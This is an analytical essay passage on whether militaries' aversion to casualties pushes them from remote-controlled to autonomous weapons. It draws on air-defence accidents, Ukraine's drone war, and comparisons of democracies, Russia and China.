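The Army general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, because they stop checking it and lose practice. Hawley argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automatic, even if the crew has the authority to stop it.

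Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less human control*, examined 28 air defence systems and set out three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, know what is happening around them, and be able to question its recommendations. The officer in the F/A-18 case seems to have met none of these conditions. The launchers fired unexpectedly, the reports of friendly jets went unnoticed, and nobody questioned the track. The crew in the Tornado case had a minute and the power to refuse, but little information to justify refusing.

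People can also make mistakes by ignoring a computer. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. SIPRI recounts that the ship's combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, believed a fighter was descending towards them. As in Kabul in 2021, the urge to protect their own side probably affected how they read the evidence.

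Automatic weapons did not cause most of the friendly fire in 2003. CNA calculates that friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the main phase of fighting. In the worst case, pilots who had been told that there were no friendly forces in the area attacked a Marine unit at Nasiriyah and killed at least ten Marines. CNA therefore thinks that people debating autonomous weapons focus too much on the final decision to fire. Planners could have helped White hours earlier by marking out safe return routes or by making sure that Patriot crews used the early warning aircraft's data. This is a good argument for adding earlier safeguards, but a weaker argument for removing the final human check, since someone who had looked closely at the track might still have saved him.

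### From missiles to people

These weapons have caused little controversy, although at least 89 countries had automatic air defences by 2017, according to SIPRI. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that worries about autonomous weapons, acknowledges in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that systems such as Phalanx have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer ones. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* describes the older systems as mostly defensive, often fixed in place, close to their operators, and limited to a few types of target. American policy also treats automatic defences of crewed vehicles and bases as a special case.

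*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) lists ways an army can keep control of a weapon that selects its own targets. The army can restrict the types of target, the area and the duration, keep civilians away, and have a supervisor who can step in. Trophy meets most of these conditions because it attacks only projectiles about to hit one vehicle, but the crew cannot supervise individual shots and people may be standing nearby. Phalanx covers perhaps a mile or two around a ship. Patriot covers a far larger area and attacks aircraft as well as missiles, so it is not surprising that the worst accidents happened with Patriot.

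The limits work much less well for a weapon that targets people. Speed and direction identify an incoming missile fairly reliably, but no similar measurement separates a soldier from a farmer. People, unlike missiles, can also surrender or turn out to be children. An attack drone that looks for people has to search a larger area for longer, which makes it harder for the person who launched it to know who is there.

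The argument from time is also weaker. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, can reportedly detect a person three kilometres away in daylight. Someone running at five metres per second would take ten minutes to reach it. An enemy with a rifle could shoot sooner, but the operator can sit somewhere safe and doesn't need to hurry to protect a machine.

The gun's maker designed it to fire fully autonomously, but prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The maker says, according to SIPRI, that every current user requires an operator to enter a password and fire manually. Some lawyers argue that autonomous fire could be lawful where no civilians would be, such as the strip between North and South Korea, but armies that wanted to protect border guards were apparently satisfied with remote control.

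Trophy can also calculate where an attacker fired from. An army could send that location to the tank's gun and have it shoot back automatically, perhaps before a second rocket arrives. The reason would again be to save the crew, but the target would now be a person, and civilians might be nearby. Once Trophy has stopped the first rocket, the crew may have several seconds to look before they shoot.

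## Why would an army that fights by remote control give up the operator?

Ukraine, a democracy, has been fighting for its survival since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. One of its main weapons is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target using video from its camera. Unlike a Reaper crew in Nevada, these pilots often work within range of Russian artillery and drones, and Russian jammers can cut their connection to the aircraft. If protecting soldiers ever gives an army a reason to move from remote control to autonomy, it should do so in Ukraine.

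### An army short of soldiers

*'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that front-line units often have only 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they are supposed to have, and some have as few as 30 percent. In some sectors, at most 12 people hold five to ten kilometres of front. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in January 2026 that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and around 2 million men were evading mobilisation. Analysts put the overall shortfall at 300,000.

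Ukraine has kept fighting despite terrible losses, as Sauer and Schörnig would expect in a war for national survival, but a great many men do not want to be among the casualties. American opinion polls hardly measure this kind of casualty aversion, because it is felt by the people who would have to fight.

A shortage of soldiers can also produce the same decisions as casualty aversion, because even a general who cared nothing for soldiers' lives would try not to waste people he couldn't replace. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, drew on dozens of interviews from early 2025 with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The paper describes removing soldiers from direct combat as the Ukrainian military's central objective, though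 no written strategy says so. CSIS calls this goal an "existential necessity" and explains it mainly by Russia's larger numbers. Ukraine can therefore show whether a strong need to preserve soldiers leads to autonomy, but it can't show that democratic values create that need.

### Robots that carry water and the wounded

Ground robots, many of which look like flatbed trolleys on tracks, are the machines that most obviously take Ukrainian soldiers out of danger. They carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to defence ministry figures in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). The robots cover the last few kilometres to the front, where drones watch every road and a truck would soon be destroyed.

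Very few of these missions involve shooting. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that about 95 percent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat. The brigade says robots now evacuate all its dead and wounded from the battlefield. In another case, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots on their way to him. Few commanders would have sent a seventh human rescue team after losing six, but the seventh robot brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre trip.

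*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack near Dobropillya in which operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots, all with machine guns, to kill a five-man Russian squad. No Ukrainian infantry took part. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat delivered an armed robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, which Ukrainian commandos had raided in person two years earlier. The robot had AI-assisted targeting, but a person operated its gun remotely. CSIS found that people had also controlled every machine in the first fully uncrewed assault, near Lyptsi in December 2024.

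Ukraine's leaders want many more of these robots. ForUA's *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* reports that President Zelensky has asked industry for at least 50,000 ground robots, and that robots could eventually take over up to a third of the infantry's functions at the front. *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* (Parakilas, 2026) reports that Fedorov, who had by then left the ministry, called in September for an army of robots. The military said its competition for new designs aimed to automate the front line and reduce "risks to military personnel".

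This is strong evidence for the second link in the claim, that the wish to protect soldiers affects what armies buy. It is much weaker evidence for the third, that this wish favours autonomy over remote control. A robot that brings water to a trench spares a soldier the walk whether a person or a computer drives it. Ground robots are also hard to automate, because even the latest machine vision struggles with churned-up mud. Autonomy has advanced furthest in small attack drones, which have never carried a crew.

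### Steering the last kilometre

Most of that autonomy is last-stage autonomy, as in Operation Spiderweb. CSIS describes a widely used system called VGI-9. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, flies the drone to the target area, and searches for a target on the video feed. After confirming the target by eye, the pilot locks on, and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. If the connection still works, the pilot can steer the drone slightly towards a weak spot, such as thinner armour on a tank.

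A rival module from a company called The Fourth Law costs only $50 to $100. The pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then tracks the target while another flies the drone.

Locking on early beats the most common kind of jammer, a portable device that protects the area within 200 to 300 metres of something valuable. A remotely piloted drone loses its signal in that area and usually misses, but one that has locked on to its target from a kilometre away no longer needs the signal.

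The pilot gives up some control in exchange. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds. If jamming cuts the connection during that time, nobody can call the drone off, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. But nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and the gun crew usually can't see where it will land. By Article 36's standard, last-stage autonomy weakens the power to intervene but leaves the most important judgment, what to attack, with someone who has just looked at the target.

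This technology spread quickly. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it contracted for that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported, but Ukraine never published such a target. According to the website Trench Art, large-scale use began in 2025 on short-range FPV drones and in 2026 on longer-range aeroplane-like drones, which can fly 30 to 200 kilometres. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, cites 130 strikes by drones with this range on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026.

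The Lyutyi, a drone that attacks Russian oil refineries, flies still longer distances. CSIS found in early 2025 that operators mostly flew its final approach by hand. By June 2026, the defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press (2026).

### How much better do these drones hit?

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. An army that once needed eight or nine drones to hit a target can often do it with one or two.

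These figures come from soldiers and manufacturers, not from measured trials. Bondar writes that several interviewees from different organisations agreed on them, which is reassuring, but the manufacturers were selling the modules and the soldiers may have been repeating the same rule of thumb. The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS gives 10 to 15 percent for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones but 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots, for whom a rise to 75 percent would be roughly a doubling rather than a fivefold improvement.

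A "hit" also may not destroy the target. The software tends to strike somewhere on a tank or trench, which may only disable a tank. Units may also have saved their few AI drones for large, slow targets that they would probably have hit anyway.

Pilots disagree too. One from Ukraine's 110th Brigade, quoted by Euromaidan Press in an undated article, called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that handles moving vehicles badly on rough ground. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* cites a Reuters interview with another pilot, call sign Mex, who hit what looked like a tank about 20 kilometres away and said he could never have done it without AI guidance. The technology has probably improved since the first pilot's complaint, and its rapid spread suggests it helps a good deal. But nobody outside the Ukrainian military can say with confidence whether it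 multiplies hits by two or by five.

### What is the software for?

Jamming seems to be the main reason for last-stage autonomy. Russian jammers disrupt Ukraine's drones, Ukraine's own jamming often does too, and hills and buildings block radio signals just as a drone dives towards its target. When an FPV drone loses its signal and crashes, the army loses a few hundred dollars, but no soldier is directly endangered. Jamming would create the same demand for autonomy even if every pilot were completely safe.

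Signal delay also makes fast targets hard to hit by remote control. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at a place the truck has already left. Software on the drone avoids this delay.

Autonomy could also save labour. A pilot must control an FPV drone constantly and so can fly only one at a time. Software could let one person supervise several, although Ukraine's experiments with swarms were still small in early 2025. Learning to fly by hand also takes many hours of practice, while a soldier can learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day. These savings would be important to an army that can't find enough recruits even if none of its pilots died.

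The danger to pilots is the only reason that is directly about soldiers' lives. FPV pilots near the front are at risk because Russian forces watch for launches, search for radio transmissions, and have units that specialise in killing drone crews. The Australian Army Research Centre's statement that drones strike "at no risk to the operator" is close to true for a Reaper crew but badly wrong for these pilots. CSIS lists the risk of detection and counterattack among the stresses that cause pilots to make mistakes. It also argues that crews who succeed in fewer attempts give the enemy less chance to find them.

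### How many operators could autonomy save?

CSIS's point about fewer attempts leads to a simple formula. A sortie here is one attempt to hit a target.

operator deaths per successful strike = deaths per sortie / share of sorties that succeed

Ukraine does not publish the number of drone operators killed, so the death rates in this example are invented, and so are all the figures in the infantry row. The success rates for drones are within the ranges CSIS gives. Suppose the army wants to destroy 3,000 Russian positions and vehicles, and one operator dies for every 2,000 drone sorties.

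| Method | Deaths per sortie | Share that succeed | Deaths per success | Deaths for 3,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry assault | 0.05 | 50% | 0.1 | 300 |
| Remote-controlled drone | 0.0005 | 15% | 0.0033 | 10 |
| Drone with last-stage autonomy | 0.0005 | 75% | 0.00067 | 2 |

With remote control, the army needs 20,000 sorties and loses 10 operators. Last-stage autonomy reduces this to 4,000 sorties and two deaths. This cuts operator deaths by 80%, but it saves only eight lives, while replacing the infantry with remote-controlled drones saved 290. Even a perfect autonomous drone could not save more than 10, because remote control had already prevented the other deaths.

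The result would be different if flying drones were much more dangerous for operators. At one death for every 120 sorties, about 167 operators would die carrying out the remote-controlled strikes. Autonomy would then save 133 of them, as many lives as the switch from infantry to remote control saved. If flying were even deadlier, autonomy would save more than the switch did. Ukraine is very unlikely to be near that rate, at which flying each of the nearly 2 million drones from 2024 once would have killed more than 16,000 operators in a year.

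The formula also gives deaths per successful strike, not total deaths. An army that uses its better drones to hit five times as many targets will fly just as many sorties and lose just as many operators. This is probably closer to what Ukraine is doing, since it has no shortage of Russian targets. Breaking Defense described the benefit of AI guidance as greater "killing power" rather than safer pilots.

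The best counterargument is that the example should count infantry rather than pilots, because a drone that hits more often may save far more infantry. If 12 people are holding several kilometres of front, their lives depend on drones stopping the Russians before they reach the trench, and a failed strike can be fatal. This is true, and Ukrainian commanders surely think about it. But better shells or more mines would protect the same trench. If we attribute every weapon that kills the enemy more efficiently to casualty aversion, the explanation covers all of military technology and we learn nothing in particular about autonomy.

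### Cables and satellites

Ukraine also has ways of dealing with jamming and danger that keep a person in control. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, which carries the video and steering signals. Jammers can't block these signals and radio detectors can't pick them up, which removes one way of finding the pilot. The connection also works when the drone is behind a hill. The pilot sees a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last second, which gives more control than last-stage autonomy does. The pilot from the 110th Brigade who disliked AI targeting expected fibre-optic drones to become more common.

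A fibre-optic cable largely solves the problem of jamming, but its spool is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive, and the cable can snag on a tree or break. Cables of 10 to 20 kilometres are common, and although some drones carry longer ones, they cannot replace a drone that flies 200 kilometres. The cable does not ease the labour shortage, because each drone still needs a skilled pilot. It also only partly protects that pilot, who must still work within a cable's length of the target and may leave a trail of glass leading back to the launch site.

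Moving the pilot further away solves a different part of the problem. Satellite internet lets someone control a machine from almost any distance, as Reaper crews have done for decades. According to Noone, Ukraine's growing supply of terminals for Starlink, the satellite network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, keeps operators connected to ground robots for far longer than ordinary radio does. Ukraine also fits terminals to some Hornets, American-designed drones with a range of up to 200 kilometres. A distant operator can then watch the flight by satellite while software handles the final approach.

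Distant control is an even better counterexample to the third link than the cable. It removes most of the danger to the operator, which was the only reason for autonomy that directly concerned soldiers' lives, and a person still chooses the target. However, somebody has to carry short-range drones close to the front, load them and launch them. A satellite terminal can also cost about as much as a cheap FPV drone, which is a lot to add to a weapon that is used only once.

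A satellite connection can also fail, and someone other than the enemy may cut it. On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian soldiers found that Starshield, the military version of Starlink, was no longer working properly. The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) reported that, according to officials, the restrictions had disrupted combat drone missions. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) attributed the restrictions to a request from the White House. But Musk and the White House denied responsibility, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026), and the system was working again the next morning.

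One commander said his drones' video feeds had stopped while they were on their way to Russian targets (NDTV, *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption*). Last-stage autonomy can't help much if the connection fails before anyone has chosen a target. A drone that finds its own target would not need the connection at all. After October, a Ukrainian planner could want such drones just so that no foreign company or president could switch them off. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, had already told Noone that he expected the Ukrainians to be working hard on full autonomy for ground robots, in case Russia and China found a cheap way to block Starlink.

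### Letting the drone choose

Someone in Ukraine may already have tried this. In *New Scientist*, the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a 2024 test near Bakhmut in which ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit a truck and a couple of soldiers. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, repeats the story but offers no evidence beyond his word. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian investigators, AI chose the final target of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

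Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets. But UNITED24 Media writes that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons, so the rule seems to rest on ministry instructions that a minister could change fairly easily. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators feel pressure to defer to the computer. His objection doesn't fit an FPV pilot who finds a tank on the screen and then locks on, because the computer has proposed nothing. It applies better to ZIR, a Ukrainian module that, according to CSIS, detects possible targets by itself from a kilometre away. Its categories include infantry and civilian cars. A tired pilot who only has to confirm what ZIR has found is in much the same position as the Patriot crews of 2003.

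In the invented example, last-stage autonomy had already cut deaths from 10 to two. Removing that pilot's decision through full autonomy would save one more soldier if it let crews launch their drones and leave at once, and if this halved the danger of each sortie. Some danger would remain because someone would still have to bring the drones forward.

There is at least one exception. The Fourth Law describes small sentry drones in front of a trench that would take off by themselves and ram incoming FPV drones. Soldiers in the trench might have only seconds to live, and the target would be a machine, so the case for automatic fire is nearly as good as for Trophy.

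For attacks on people and vehicles, the main attraction of autonomy is that it saves labour. The Fourth Law wants pilots only to launch a drone and mark a point on a map. The drone would then fly there, find a target, bomb it and return in radio silence. One soldier with a day's training might then do the work of many skilled pilots. An army short of 300,000 people would want that even if its pilots were perfectly safe.

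## Do governments that tolerate heavy losses keep more human control?

Ukraine adopted last-stage autonomy while it was desperately short of soldiers, so its experience can't show whether an army with soldiers to spare would have done the same. Comparing countries may help, because if casualty aversion leads to automation separately from troop shortages, governments less sensitive to losses should automate less, other things being equal.

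Governments rarely differ only in their tolerance for casualties. Democracies also tend to be rich, and labour becomes more expensive as a country develops. An army in a rich country therefore has the same reason as a car factory to buy machines and employ fewer people, even if nobody worries about casualties. Gartzke, whose theory of wars between machines came up earlier, asked in a 2001 article whether democracies and other states anticipate casualties differently when they prepare for war. One way to check is to compare how much equipment they buy per soldier. But a democracy that buys more equipment per soldier than a dictatorship may be doing so to avoid casualties or because its wages are high.

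### Who loses fewer soldiers?

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2010), in *Bear Any Burden?*, studied deaths in wars between states from 1900 to 2005 and found that highly democratic states lost significantly fewer soldiers and civilians. Their explanation is that leaders who answer to voters try hard to limit deaths, mainly by building stronger forces in wartime, joining more powerful coalitions, choosing battlefield strategies that lose fewer lives, and fighting in places that don't border their own territory. A government could do all four without autonomous weapons, using crewed aircraft and ordinary artillery.

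In *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties*, Horowitz, Simpson and Stam (2011) studied how armies recruited from 1815 onward. Only 52 of the 286 armies whose recruitment method they knew relied on volunteers. They expected conscript armies to suffer more casualties, on the theory that states waste what they don't pay the market price for. A government has to attract each volunteer with pay and conditions, so replacing one who dies is expensive, but it can draft another conscript.

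Conscript armies did suffer more casualties. Regime type had no significant effect in the simplest version of the analysis, so the researchers looked at how it combined with recruitment and with who started the war. This table gives the casualties their model predicts for one army in one war, leaving out cases with more than a million casualties:

| Army | Strong democracy | Strong autocracy |
|---|---|---|
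| Volunteers, started the war | 11,080 | 5,542 |
| Conscripts, started the war | 16,596 | 32,129 |
| Volunteers, attacked | 6,480 | 19,638 |
| Conscripts, attacked | 156,166 | 36,505 |

In the bottom row, a democracy that comes under attack and drafts its citizens suffers about four times as many casualties as an autocracy in the same position. Horowitz and his co-authors take this as evidence that democracies will bear enormous losses to survive, which fits Ukraine. But the result depends on excluding the largest cases. When they are included, the order reverses, to about 215,000 casualties for the democracy and 299,000 for the autocracy. Some of the groups are also very small, with only four cases of volunteer armies in democracies that came under attack. The table is stronger evidence that recruitment affects casualties than that democracy does.

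It is also uncertain whether democratic leaders have more to fear than dictators from a war with heavy losses. *The political cost of war mobilization in democracies and dictatorships* describes recent research which concluded that fighting or losing a war does them no more political harm than it does dictators, but argues that mobilising a country for war should still do them more. If so, democratic leaders may most want to avoid a draft, and machines that replace soldiers would help them avoid one whether or not the machines need an operator.

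### Sending someone else the bill

Caverley's *Democratic Militarism* (2014) argues that voters like expensive weapons partly because other people pay for them. In its theory, a government needs the support of the median-income voter to win a majority. This voter earns less than the average, because a few very rich people pull the average up, and so pays less than an equal share of an income tax.

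Suppose a country has three voters, who earn $30,000, $50,000 and $220,000 and pay tax in proportion to income. The government proposes a weapon that costs $3,000. Each voter values the added security at $700, so the weapon is worth only $2,100 in total and the country should not buy it. But the two poorer voters would pay just $300 and $500, so they gain from the purchase and outvote the third, who would pay $2,200. If the government instead proposed to draft soldiers by lottery, all three would face the same risk, and the two poorer voters could not shift most of the burden to the richest.

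Caverley concludes that democracies will buy too much equipment and use it in wars that aren't worth their cost, and that more inequality makes this worse. He cites a 1967 poll in which only 44 percent of Americans said that the Vietnam War had affected their personal lives, and more of those people mentioned inflation than casualties. But the same poll contains evidence for the simpler theory. When pollsters asked what troubled people most about the war, 31 percent mentioned casualties or killing and only 7 percent mentioned its rising cost.

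The book's other evidence includes surveys that link income to attitudes, and studies of Britain as it extended the vote in the nineteenth century, the United States in Vietnam and Israel in southern Lebanon. *The Political Economy of Democratic Militarism* reports that opinion data from several democracies also fit the theory. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (Lake, Coyne and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book, the political scientist David Lake objects that the underlying economic model has done poorly in other areas of policy. Many taxes fall heavily on people with modest incomes, and the rich can influence governments without winning votes. That seems a serious problem for a theory that depends on the middle voter both paying little and getting what they want.

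Lake also suggests that the theory may work in reverse in autocracies. A ruling group drawn from the rich can tax the poor or force them into the army, so it should prefer armies with many soldiers and less equipment. This is close to the prediction at the start of this section, but it is based on who supplies the money and soldiers rather than on how anyone feels about deaths. It is very hard to tell the two explanations apart from what countries buy. Neither explanation gives a voter much reason to care whether a person or a computer picks the target.

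### Counting drones

Sauer and Schörnig offer simple evidence that democracies particularly like uncrewed weapons. In a 2011 survey of the world's armed forces, 24 of the 34 countries that owned medium or heavy drones (71 percent) were democracies, meaning that they scored at least 6 on a scale from −10 to 10. However, somewhat more than half of all countries were democracies by the same measure at the time, so about 19 of the 34 would have been democracies by chance alone. Wealth could easily explain the remaining five or so.

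Studies that account for other influences reach different results. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) found that both democracies and autocracies were more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes. They suggest that democracies and autocracies each have their own incentives to do so. Countries that faced territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most advanced drones.

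Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Regime type made no significant difference until 2010, after which non-democracies became significantly more likely than democracies to do both. They attribute this change to China, which had begun to export armed drones.

*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, an article in Majalla by the same three researchers, reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Eighteen more countries obtained them by 2019. Eleven of those bought them from China, and nine of the 11 were not democracies. Over the whole period, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones. The United States exported them only to France, because it had agreed in 1987 to restrict missile exports and had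 treated large drones as missiles ever since. China never formally joined that agreement, and it asked buyers fewer questions about what they would do with the drones.

The pattern changed when a new seller entered the market, and there is no sign that dictators had become more worried about losing soldiers. Drone ownership is therefore weak evidence of casualty aversion. It is equally weak evidence that autocracies want drones more than democracies do, since many democracies may have wanted drones they couldn't buy.

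The number of countries with drones depends on which drones are counted. Around 2010, three countries had armed drones and 34 had medium and heavy ones. New Lines Institute's *As Drones Proliferate, Authoritarian Regimes Profit* counts 60 countries operating military drones at that time, a number that has since passed 95. The number of states using drones also rose, from 16 in 2018 to 40 by 2023, according to data cited by Lawfare.

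None of these counts measures autonomy. They include the Reaper, whose crew chooses every target, but leave out a Patriot battery in automatic mode because it isn't a drone. By SIPRI's count, automatic air defences are also far too widespread to be a speciality of democracies. A proper comparison would need the share of attacks in which a person chose the target. No government publishes that, so the best evidence comes from close study of individual countries.

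### Russia

Russia is the obvious candidate for a government that tolerates heavy losses. CSIS estimated in January 2026 that Russia had nearly 1.2 million soldiers killed, wounded or missing in Ukraine by the end of 2025, including as many as 325,000 dead. It put Ukraine's losses at 500,000 to 600,000, including 100,000 to 140,000 dead. The Soviet Union lost about 15,000 soldiers in nearly ten years in Afghanistan, less than a twentieth of CSIS's upper estimate for Russian deaths in Ukraine. Both sides' losses in Ukraine have grown in another year of fighting since these estimates.

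Russia also fits poorly with the theory that states protect soldiers they have to pay for. After the mobilisation of September 2022 drove hundreds of thousands of men abroad, the Kremlin relied mostly on paid recruits, along with prisoners. In July 2024 the city of Moscow raised its signing bonus to 1.9 million roubles, nearly two years of average Russian pay. Commanders still sent men who had cost that much across open fields in small groups, knowing that many would die.

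Russia has tolerated heavy losses, but it has automated its weapons in much the same way as Ukraine instead of relying on remote-controlled drones and more infantry. This suggests that tolerance of losses does not protect human control. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone called the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone carried a small computer built around a module from the American chip company Nvidia. It apparently navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground, because jamming made satellite navigation unreliable. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, and wreckage is better evidence of a drone's hardware than of what its software did in flight. But Ukrainian investigators drew a similar conclusion about the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

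Russia also adopted fibre-optic drones, the main alternative to autonomous ones. Its forces began using them in 2024 and were the first to fly them in large numbers. An army that cares little for its soldiers thus invested both in weapons that reduce human control and in weapons that preserve it. Both kinds defeat jamming, so this is what one would expect if jamming was the main reason both sides adopted them.

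The two armies may not be independent cases, because they capture each other's drones and copy what works. Ukraine might have automated to save soldiers and Russia might then have automated to keep up, which would make casualty aversion an indirect cause of Russian autonomy as well. This explanation is less convincing for fibre-optic drones, where Ukraine did most of the copying. Russia also had its own reasons to automate from the start, since Ukrainian jammers brought down Russian drones too.

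The Kremlin isn't wholly indifferent to deaths either. In 2015 President Putin made military deaths a state secret even in peacetime, which suggests that the government worries about how people will react to them. Russia's reliance on prisoners and recruits from poor regions also keeps losses away from wealthier families in Moscow and St Petersburg. Russia is therefore better described as selective about whose deaths matter, and less casualty-averse than a democracy fighting a war of choice.

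### China

China has not fought a war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so nobody knows how many losses its leaders would accept, but there are signs that casualties worry them. After a deadly clash with Indian troops in the Himalayas in June 2020, India soon announced that 20 of its soldiers had died, while China waited eight months to admit to four deaths. Many Chinese soldiers also grew up under the one-child policy, and the death of an only child can leave parents with nobody to support them in old age. Because the Communist Party claims to look after the people, it might find thousands of such families harder to manage than an election.

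Chinese doctrine, however, gives other reasons for automation. The government's 2019 defence white paper said that war was evolving towards "informationized" warfare, built on networks and data, and that "intelligent" warfare, in which AI plays a central part, was on the horizon. Elsa Kania, an American researcher, wrote in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some Chinese military thinkers expect combat to become too fast for humans to follow. Sauer and Schörnig also give speed as a reason for democracies to automate.

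China also has an unusual ability to mass-produce drones. Singer and Van Oudenaren (2025), in *China's Burgeoning Drone Arsenal Shows Power of Civil-Military Fusion*, expect that China's large civilian drone industry means it would probably use drones on an unprecedented scale in a war over Taiwan. Assigning a pilot to each one would take a huge number of people, so mass production could itself create demand for autonomy.

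In 2018, China told the United Nations that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that nobody can switch off and that learn in ways people don't expect, so hardly any real weapon would qualify. A Harpy-like drone with an off switch, for example, would be allowed. This position shows that China wanted to stay free to choose, but it is little evidence of what China will build.

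### Autocrats who distrust their soldiers

Robert Work, then the deputy US defence secretary, thought autocracies would automate more than democracies. In a December 2015 speech quoted in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016), he said that authoritarian regimes regard people as "weaknesses in the machine" and "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions." If he is right, autocracies could lose human control for a reason unrelated to saving lives.

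Soldiers sometimes refuse orders. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and in August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, which helped end the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that drones reduce the number of people a ruler has to persuade. A few loyal operators in one building can do what once required a regiment. In CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, Fuhrmann says that drones give leaders more centralised control and so appeal to those who distrust the military.

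These are good arguments for remote control but much weaker ones for autonomy, and Work doesn't keep the two separate. A dictator who fears disobedience wants to know what every unit is doing and to be able to stop it. A drone with a video link and a trusted officer at the controls allows both, whereas a drone that picks its own targets might itself fail to follow orders. Even without an operator, the dictator has to trust whoever writes the software, loads the explosives and decides where to send the drone, and a disloyal programmer could do more harm than a disloyal pilot.

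The Soviet Union faced this choice with nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s it developed Perimeter, a system meant to launch its missiles if an American attack killed the leadership. According to the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered making it fully automatic but left the final step to a few officers in a deep bunker. The planners served a highly controlling government, yet they trusted a few chosen officers more than a computer. We can't infer from one decision about nuclear weapons how a ruler would treat a cheap drone, but the decision is evidence against Work's word "naturally".

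Recent Russian history offers little support for Work's view either. In June 2023 the Wagner mercenary group sent columns towards Moscow, a clear demonstration that armed men can be unreliable. Putin told the fighters to sign contracts with the defence ministry, go home or leave for Belarus. He did not try to replace them with robots, though he could hardly have done so in 2023.

The argument is stronger when it is based on competence. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years about officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their orders, make decisions, deploy their troops or handle surprises. A commander with that opinion of junior officers might well prefer a computer's judgement to theirs. This would reduce human control even in a perfectly loyal army, and commanders in democracies with poorly trained operators could be tempted to do the same.

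Work also had an interest in warning that rivals would go further, because he led a Pentagon effort to keep ahead of Russia and China through robotics and AI. According to WestExec, a Washington consulting firm, he elsewhere gave a more ordinary explanation, that both countries had concluded that AI was the way to "leapfrog" the United States.

### One cause among several

Governments can move towards autonomous weapons without being averse to casualties. Russia did so while losing soldiers at a rate no Western government would accept in a war of choice, and the Soviet Union put automatic defences on tanks before the United States did. Casualty aversion also doesn't always lead to autonomy. The United States spent two decades using drones to keep pilots out of danger, and people controlled those drones throughout.

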